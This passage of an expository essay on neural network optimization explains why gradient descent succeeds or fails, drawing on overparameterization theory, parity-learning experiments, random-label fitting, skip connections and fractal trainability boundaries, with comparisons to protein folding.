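For networks without nonlinear units, researchers have ruled out poor minima without assuming randomness. Huang and Deng note that this result holds for the squared loss but not for the usual classification loss, and that deeper networks can have saddle points where the loss does not curve downward in any direction. The origin is such a point for three weights in a row with the loss (w_1 w_2 w_3 − 1)^2. If every weight starts at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1, gradient descent takes about 5,000 steps to bring the weights to 0.5, compared with 35 steps for two weights in a row.

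Dauphin and colleagues described saddle points as an obstacle because the plateaus around them slow training and can look like minima. The argument about saddle points may explain why large networks rarely end at a high loss, but not why they reach a low one quickly.

### A curve of solutions

Overparameterization offers an explanation that does cover speed. The smallest example is again a network with two weights in a row, now called a and b, with the loss

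L = (ab − 1)²/2

Its solutions form the curve ab = 1, since the two weights have only one equation to satisfy. The slopes are (ab − 1)b along a and (ab − 1)a along b. Adding their squares gives

squared gradient = (ab − 1)²(a² + b²) = 2L(a² + b²)

The gradient can therefore be zero only where the loss is zero or at the saddle point at the origin, so gradient descent has nowhere else to get stuck.

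The same formula gives the speed. Let r = ab − 1 be the error. A step with learning rate η changes it to

new r = r x [1 − η(a² + b²) + η² r ab]

For a small learning rate, the last term is negligible. If a² + b² stays above a positive constant c, each step multiplies the error by at most about 1 − ηc and the loss by at most about the square of that factor. The loss then shrinks geometrically, as it does in a round bowl.

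The starting point usually gives such a number c. Each small step changes a² and b² by the same amount, so the difference a² − b² stays constant, and a² + b² can't be smaller than that difference. From (2, 0), for example, c is 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error shrinks by 40 to 44 percent per step, and the weights end near (2.04, 0.49). From (0, 2) they end near (0.49, 2.04), and from (−2, 0) near (−2.04, −0.49). Descent also succeeds if a = b at the start, except at the origin. Only starts on the line a = −b lead to the saddle point.

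This landscape has an overall slope but no single lowest state. Each start leads to a nearby point on the curve.

### Why solutions lie near every start

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, generalize the example with a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It requires a positive number μ such that, throughout some region,

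squared gradient ≥ μL

In the two-weight example, μ is 2c. Under this condition, the slope cannot be small where the loss is large, which rules out a golf-course landscape.

Unlike convexity, the condition allows for curved sets of solutions. The points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss, but halfway between them the loss is 0.16. The loss also rises between solutions that are much closer together, so the landscape isn't convex even right beside a solution. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) concludes that convexity cannot be the basis for analysing overparameterized networks, even locally.

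The condition also limits how far the weights travel. With very small steps, √L falls by at least √μ/2 for each unit of distance, so the whole journey is at most

2√(starting loss/μ)

For the start at (2, 0), the initial loss is 0.5 and μ is 8, so the distance can be at most 0.5. The actual distance was 0.49. If the condition holds everywhere within the maximum distance of the start, that region must contain a solution. Liu and colleagues prove similar results for ordinary gradient descent and SGD in a region whose radius is of order 1/μ.

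With many training examples, a matrix called the tangent kernel takes the place of a² + b². Each entry compares how two of the network's outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is λ, the condition holds for the squared loss with μ = 2λ. λ can be positive only if there are at least as many weights as outputs to fit. When there are more weights than outputs, Liu and colleagues expect the condition to fail only near a small part of the landscape, which is the origin in the case of two weights and one example.

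In a wide version of the example, the output is (a_1 b_1 + ... + a_m b_m)/√m, with m hidden units and random starting weights of size about 1. The tangent kernel is the average of a² + b² over the units, which is about 2 however many units there are. To change the output by 1, the weights must move a total distance of about 0.7. With 10,000 units, two random starts are about 200 apart, so each is much closer to a solution than to the other start. A typical weight moves by only about 0.005, which leaves the tangent kernel and the speed of convergence almost unchanged.

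For nonlinear networks with a linear output layer, Liu and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue also barely changes near a random start, and that the change shrinks as one over the square root of the width. A wide enough network therefore meets the condition all the way to a solution.

This guarantee fully resolves Levinthal's argument for very wide networks, but the explanation differs from the one for proteins because a very wide network only has to reach a solution close to its starting point. The guarantee also holds for any labels, including random ones, so these networks can be trained without anything like minimal frustration.

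### Connected low-loss sets

In *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, Nguyen (2019) proved a result about the whole landscape rather than the neighbourhood of a random start. It applies to fully connected networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, and to any loss that is a convex function of the outputs. If one hidden layer has more units than there are training examples, then from every setting of the weights there is a path that brings the loss arbitrarily close to its lowest value without ever raising it. If the first hidden layer has at least twice as many units as there are examples, the settings with a loss below any given level also form one connected set.

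The core of the proof covers data in which no example's input is a weighted sum of the others, and units whose function can be inverted. It connects two settings of the weights like this:

1. Gradually change the upper layers of the first network until they match those of the second. Adjust the first layer along the way so that the outputs, and therefore the loss, stay constant.
2. Choose a set of outputs with a lower loss than either network has.
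3. Adjust the first layer of each network so that its outputs move in a straight line to the chosen ones. Because the loss is a convex function of the outputs, it never rises above its starting value.

Both networks end at the same point, so a path joins them. The proof extends to any distinct examples if the network has a wide hidden layer, because that layer can make their representations independent.

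The two-weight network is too narrow for this. Any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must pass through a point where ab is zero and the loss is 0.5. A second hidden unit removes the barrier, as in Draxler and colleagues' account of spare units, because it can produce the output while the first unit's weights change sign. The network now has two units for one example, which is the ratio in the theorem, although the theorem does not cover purely linear units.

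Nguyen points out that connected sets do not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum. The theorem rules out deep traps in very wide networks, but not a mostly flat, golf-course landscape. The convergence proofs rule out such a landscape, but only near a random starting point.

### How far the proofs reach

Practical networks are much narrower than the proofs require. For the 60,000 MNIST images, Nguyen's stronger result requires a first hidden layer of 120,000 units, but the digit network has 50. If each training token counts as an example, the language model with 400 billion weights would need a layer of more than 17 trillion units, about 40 times its number of weights. Earlier proofs that gradient descent reaches zero training error required every hidden layer to be very wide, not just the first.

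Liu and colleagues' condition also fails for the digit network, even though it trains well. The network has 42,200 weights to fit 600,000 numbers (ten outputs for each of 60,000 images), so the smallest eigenvalue of its tangent kernel is zero everywhere.

If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can be guaranteed to train every narrow network quickly. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights fit all the training examples is NP-complete, even for a network with two hidden units and one output unit that each give only 0 or 1. The problem becomes hard as the number of inputs and examples grows. As with protein folding, this result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that typical data are hard to fit. It also depends on allowing only two hidden units, since a network with more hidden units than examples can fit any distinct examples as closely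 as one likes.

Liu and colleagues suggest how the theory might extend to large models that cannot fit their data exactly. The condition might hold as long as the loss is above some threshold, and training might stop before the loss falls below it. Gradient descent would then reach the threshold quickly even if no perfect solution existed. They prove approximate convergence under this assumption, but they only conjecture that large models satisfy it.

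Gradient descent may learn faster on real data than worst-case proofs suggest. Suppose two examples are so similar that the tangent kernel has 1 on its diagonal and 0.999 off it. Its eigenvalues are then 1.999 and 0.001. If both outputs have to rise by the same amount, the larger eigenvalue sets the rate at which the error shrinks. If one has to rise and the other has to fall by the same amount, the smaller eigenvalue sets the rate, and learning is about 2,000 times slower. The smallest eigenvalue therefore gives far too pessimistic an estimate of learning speed when similar examples have similar labels, as they often do in real data. A proof that covers every possible labelling can't assume that they do.

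These proofs are also limited because the very wide networks they cover hardly change their hidden units, which researchers call lazy training. Such a network in effect learns to combine features that its random starting weights provided. Practical networks also learn new features, so the proofs explain an easier kind of training than the one engineers use.

Newer theories follow the features as they change. Huang and Deng describe several that track the whole distribution of hidden units during training, usually in the limit of infinite width. They name the effects of finite width and finite data as the main open problems. The change from lazy training to feature learning is sharp in some models and gradual in others. As of 2026, researchers can prove that gradient descent succeeds when a network is wide enough for a solution to lie close to every starting point, but they have no comparably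 general proof for networks of ordinary width that learn features.

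## Experiments in which the helpful structure is removed

The convergence proofs show that training succeeds when a network has enough spare weights. Experiments can also test what training depends on by removing something and checking whether training still works. If gradient descent avoids Levinthal's search because it follows a slope toward the solution, it should face that search again on a task without the slope.

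### Parity, a task with almost no slope

In the parity task, each input is a string of n random bits. The label indicates whether an odd number of the bits at k fixed positions are 1. The network is trained on labelled examples, without being given the positions, and has to predict the labels of new strings. With 50 bits there are 19,600 possible sets of three positions and about 10^10 sets of ten.

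Suppose the hidden positions are 1, 2 and 3 and a learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. Its predictions are right whenever bits 3 and 4 are equal, which is half the time. A guess of 7, 8 and 9 is also right half the time, so getting two of the three positions correct doesn't improve accuracy. The landscape of guesses is a golf course, flat at 50 percent accuracy except at the one correct set. By contrast, a protein with two thirds of its native contacts already has a lower energy than one with none.

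A network adjusts continuous weights instead of guessing sets, so its gradient might still contain a hint. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that the hint is tiny. For the squared loss, only one part of the gradient depends on the hidden rule. It is the average, over all inputs, of the label times the rate at which the output changes with each weight. Different parities are uncorrelated, so they behave like axes at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of this average for all the possible rules can add up to no more than some fixed number G², which depends on the network. With M equally likely rules, the mean square is then at most

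G²/M

For any architecture, the part of the gradient that depends on the hidden rule is typically at most G/140 when the rule uses three of 50 bits, and about G/100,000 when it uses ten. The rest of the gradient is the same for every rule, so the loss may slope steeply but hardly at all toward the answer.

In an experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a network had to learn the parity of a hidden set of bits, and each of the d input bits had an even chance of belonging to the set. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, enough to compute any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing. The researchers write that local minima and saddle points don't seem to be the cause. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar difficulty for a single parity fixed in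 advance. For two simple networks, the number of training steps needed grows exponentially with the number of bits in the parity.

Each example rules out about half the wrong sets, so 40 examples are usually enough to single out one set among 10^10. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, finds that set in roughly n³ operations (125,000 for 50 bits) if all the labels are correct. As with the random patterns that Zambon and colleagues' network could not memorize, a solution exists but gradient descent does not reach it.

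### Learning from a very slight tilt

Gradient descent can learn a parity that depends on only a few of the input bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on parities of k bits hidden among n, where k was two to four and n was 10, 20 or 30. All of them could learn the task within 100,000 steps, and the number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. Some of the networks were very small, including one with a single unit whose output is a sine wave, so the proofs for very wide networks can't explain the result.

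The weights on the hidden bits grew steadily while the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time, before suddenly dropping. Although the training curves look like those of a blind search, a blind search sometimes succeeds early, and Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. The time needed also depended mostly on the starting weights, and much less on which examples the network saw.

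The paper's analysis of one ReLU unit with every weight starting at 1 shows why more hidden bits require many more examples. Suppose the input has 51 bits, written as 1 and −1, four hidden bits determine the label, and the loss falls as the output agrees better with the label. The average gradient then has a magnitude of about 0.0011 for each hidden bit and 0.00007 for each other bit. Each example contributes 0, 1 or −1 to that average, so it takes about 380,000 examples for the signal to become as large as the noise. With ten hidden bits, the same formula gives about 3 × 10^11 examples.

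The loss landscape for sparse parity is thus like a golf course with a very slight slope toward the solution. The slope is enough for gradient descent to succeed when the parity depends on three or four hidden bits, but it weakens so fast with each further bit that it makes little practical difference for ten or more.

### Putting the slope back

One remedy is to train the network on the intermediate answers. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) combine the hidden bits two at a time, then the results two at a time, and so on. For eight hidden bits among 50, this replaces one search among 5 x 10^8 sets with seven searches, each among at most 1,540 pairs. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer trained on all the intermediate answers learns the task in one gradient step. Without those answers, even exponentially small errors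 in the gradient can keep a gradient method from learning in any practical number of steps.

In the foldon model, folding in units saves time in the same way. Each folded unit has to be stable enough to last until the next one forms, whereas in the parity task a person supplies the partial answers.

Those answers need not be in every example. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers to compute the parity of all 50 input bits. Some examples gave only the answer, and others also wrote out the running parity after each bit. When three quarters of the examples had these worked solutions, the model learned quickly. When only a quarter did, its accuracy was still at chance after about 10 million examples. It had learned to produce correct worked solutions, but it did so only a quarter of the time,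 and its most likely reply was a short guess. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then made the worked solutions more common and soon brought accuracy to 100 percent.

The written steps can also be temporary. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to write out the steps, then removed them from the training data one at a time until it gave the parity directly. They proved that this works for a simplified transformer, although learning the same thing from plain labelled examples is computationally hard. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a similar method in which the model generates its own intermediate tokens and each phase of training adds one bit to the parity. Each change in the data changes the loss landscape, and training on a series of easy landscapes can lead to weights that the network would not have found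 on the last one alone.

Changing the training inputs can also make parities learnable. In *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) tested on uniformly random strings of n bits, but drew half the training strings with each bit having a 1/n chance of being 1. With 50 bits, about 37 percent of those strings contain exactly one 1, and the label then shows whether that position is part of the hidden parity. An ordinary two-layer ReLU network trained on such data learned parities, including those of many bits, even with some labels wrong. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) had already proved in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* that showing strings with few 1s first helps, but Medvedev and colleagues argue that the mixture matters more than the order.

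Such help may not require much design. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) proved in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* that if every input bit is biased by a random amount, a two-layer network can learn any function of a few bits from about n² examples. They conclude that hard cases are rare. But the remedies do not always combine well. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) found that uneven inputs make parity easy to learn directly but make step-by-step training worse.

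### Labels with no pattern at all

In these parity experiments, the network usually sees new examples at every step and must find the rule. When Barak and colleagues reused a small fixed set of examples, the network could memorize them first and discover the rule much later. Memorizing doesn't require the rule and is apparently much easier.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by replacing the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones. These are their results without a weight penalty or altered copies of the images:

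| Network | Weights per image | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 33 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 28 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 35 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 24 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

Training on random labels took longer than training on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor, and Zhang and colleagues did not adjust any settings. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2 percent of about a million random labels in 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted images of pure noise, and began to do so sooner than they did for real images with random labels. Only the small AlexNet with a penalty on large weights failed to converge on random labels.

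Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned ten labels to 50,000 images, choosing one of 10^50,000 possible assignments, and the networks fit it. A data set therefore does not need to be specially selected for these networks to fit it. Proteins differ sharply in this respect, since most random amino acid sequences do not settle into a single structure. With 24 or more weights per image, the network can adjust its answer to one image without spoiling its answers to the others, so few conflicts remain to hinder the search.

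That explanation depends on the network having spare weights, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses that networks in such experiments have far more weights than examples. Without that surplus, Zambon and colleagues' network could fit random labels only up to a limit. Large language models also lack the surplus, so their success must depend partly on patterns in the text.

The random-label networks also reached the bottom of the training landscape, but their test accuracy was no better than guessing. They may still have learned something, since the images have structure even when the labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that such training can help or hurt a network when it later learns new images, depending on the conditions.

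A simple pattern in the task is neither enough to make training work nor always necessary. Gradient descent can't find the rule for parity, even though that rule can be stated in one sentence, and it easily fits random labels, which follow no rule.

### Depth, skip connections and starting weights

Other experiments keep the data the same and change the network. A chain of single weights shows how depth can flatten a landscape. If the chain has 156 weights, all equal to w, and the input is 1, the output is w^156. With a target of 1 and squared error as the loss, w = 1 is a solution. At w = 0.9, the output is almost zero and changing any one weight hardly affects it, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 needs about 360,000 steps to reach the solution. From w = 0.8, it needs about 3 x 10^13. From w = 1.1, the first step sends every weight past minus one trillion, and training diverges.

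A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so each layer of the chain now multiplies the signal by 1 + w. If all the weights start at the same value between −0.01 and 0.01, the whole chain multiplies the signal by between 0.2 and 4.7, and the gradient is a reasonable size from the start of training.

In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017), Li, Xu and colleagues removed the skip connections from ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers. They trained each version on CIFAR-10 and plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice around the trained weights. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make its landscape look sharper without changing what it computes, so they scaled the directions of each slice to the size of the network's weights.

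The skip connections made little difference in the 20-layer network. Without them, the 56-layer network had large chaotic regions where the gradient did not point toward the minimum, and the 110-layer network was worse. With them, the low region of the 110-layer network had almost the same width and shape as the 20-layer network's. Li and colleagues could not train a 156-layer network without skip connections, even at very low learning rates. Making the layers two to eight times wider also removed the chaotic regions from the 56-layer network.

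"Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" uses its plots to explain why starting weights matter. An untrained network usually has a loss below 2.5. In the networks that train well, the smooth region around the minimum extends up to a loss of 4 or more, so a random start probably lies inside it. In deep networks without skip connections, the smooth region ends at a lower loss, and a random start probably lies outside it, where the gradient is uninformative.

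This is the most funnel-like account of training success in these experiments, because removing one design feature destroys the broad slope and training then fails. But the starting weights do not lie on the plotted slices, and a loss below 4 does not prove that a point is in the smooth region. A slice can also look convex when the full landscape isn't. Li and colleagues checked for this by computing the most negative curvature at each plotted point. In smooth-looking areas, it was much smaller in magnitude than the largest positive curvature.

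*Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) argues that deep networks learn slowly near points in the landscape where units switch off, duplicate one another or become combinations of other units, and that skip connections prevent stalling by removing these points. This alternative explanation does not require a broad funnel.

### The edge between training and diverging

The learning rate also affects whether training converges. In a perfect bowl, training converges below a single threshold rate and diverges above it. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped the boundary between convergence and divergence for a network with 16 hidden units and 272 weights, trained on 272 random examples. He gave the two layers separate learning rates, trained the network with every pair of rates on a fine grid, and coloured each point by whether training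 converged. He then enlarged part of the boundary about 50 times in succession, doubling the magnification each time.

New detail kept appearing in the boundary over more than ten powers of ten in scale. The same happened with ReLU units, no nonlinear units, small batches, or a single training example, and when one axis of the grid was the average of the starting weights. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports that the estimates of the boundary's dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, where a smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. It also finds a similar boundary for small versions of the transformers used in language models.

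Even a simple loss can produce a fractal boundary. In *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024), adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss produced one when the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) proves that a fractal can also separate the starting points that converge from those that don't. Its example uses the loss (uv − 0.5)²/2 + 0.1(u² + v²), which is close to the two-weight network discussed earlier. With small enough steps, the unpredictability disappears and gradient descent goes to the nearest solution.

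These boundaries show that the search method can cause failure on an otherwise easy landscape. But *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (2026) cites a proof by Kong and Tao that large steps can also help gradient descent escape local minima by making its motion chaotic. A folding protein has no real counterpart to this, because its steps cannot overshoot a valley and grow without limit.

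We also can't infer much from the fractal detail about how rare good settings are. Well inside the region where training succeeds, a small change in learning rate does no harm. But Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best settings usually lie near the edge of that region, and that he chose by hand which regions to enlarge.

### Evolution and engineering

People have selected networks that train, much as evolution selected amino acid sequences that fold. For example, engineers tried deep networks without skip connections and abandoned them because they would not train. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that deep learning's practical "tips and tricks", such as ways to set the starting weights, would make an even longer list than its successes. Medvedev and colleagues say that much of the current innovation lies in finding good training data.

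But evolution had to find a separate sequence for each protein, whereas engineers reuse the same few designs for many tasks. The networks that classified real images also fitted random labels with the same settings. If training depended on a rare match between network and data, as a protein's folding depends on its sequence, it should have failed when the labels were scrambled. Engineers also choose the learning rate and batch size, which are part of the search, not the landscape. Choosing networks therefore looks more like finding a few generally useful rules than like finding one sequence among an astronomical number of possibilities.

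The main objection is that published successes hide the failures. Barak and colleagues counted a network as able to learn a parity if at least 5 of 25 runs succeeded at the best of four learning rates. A network can therefore pass even if 20 runs fail at its best learning rate and all runs fail at the other three. This explicit criterion suits their question of whether gradient descent can learn parity at all, but it does not measure how often training works. Goodfellow and colleagues had the same reservation about their own smooth landscapes.

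Nobody can yet say whether trainable combinations of network design, starting weights, step size and data set are as rare as foldable sequences. A fair test would draw all four at random and report every run. Sohl-Dickstein's grids include the failed runs, but they cover only one tiny network and regions he picked.

Whether the data need special structure depends on the purpose of training. A network with enough spare weights can fit almost any labels, but predicting new examples requires structure. If a rule assigns an independent random label to every 50-bit string, the labels of some strings carry no information about the labels of the rest. Nearly all possible rules are of this kind, and the tasks that people give to networks are rare exceptions. Among rules that depend on only a few of the inputs, however, Cornacchia and colleagues' result suggests that easily learned ones are common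 and that parity on perfectly uniform inputs is the exception.
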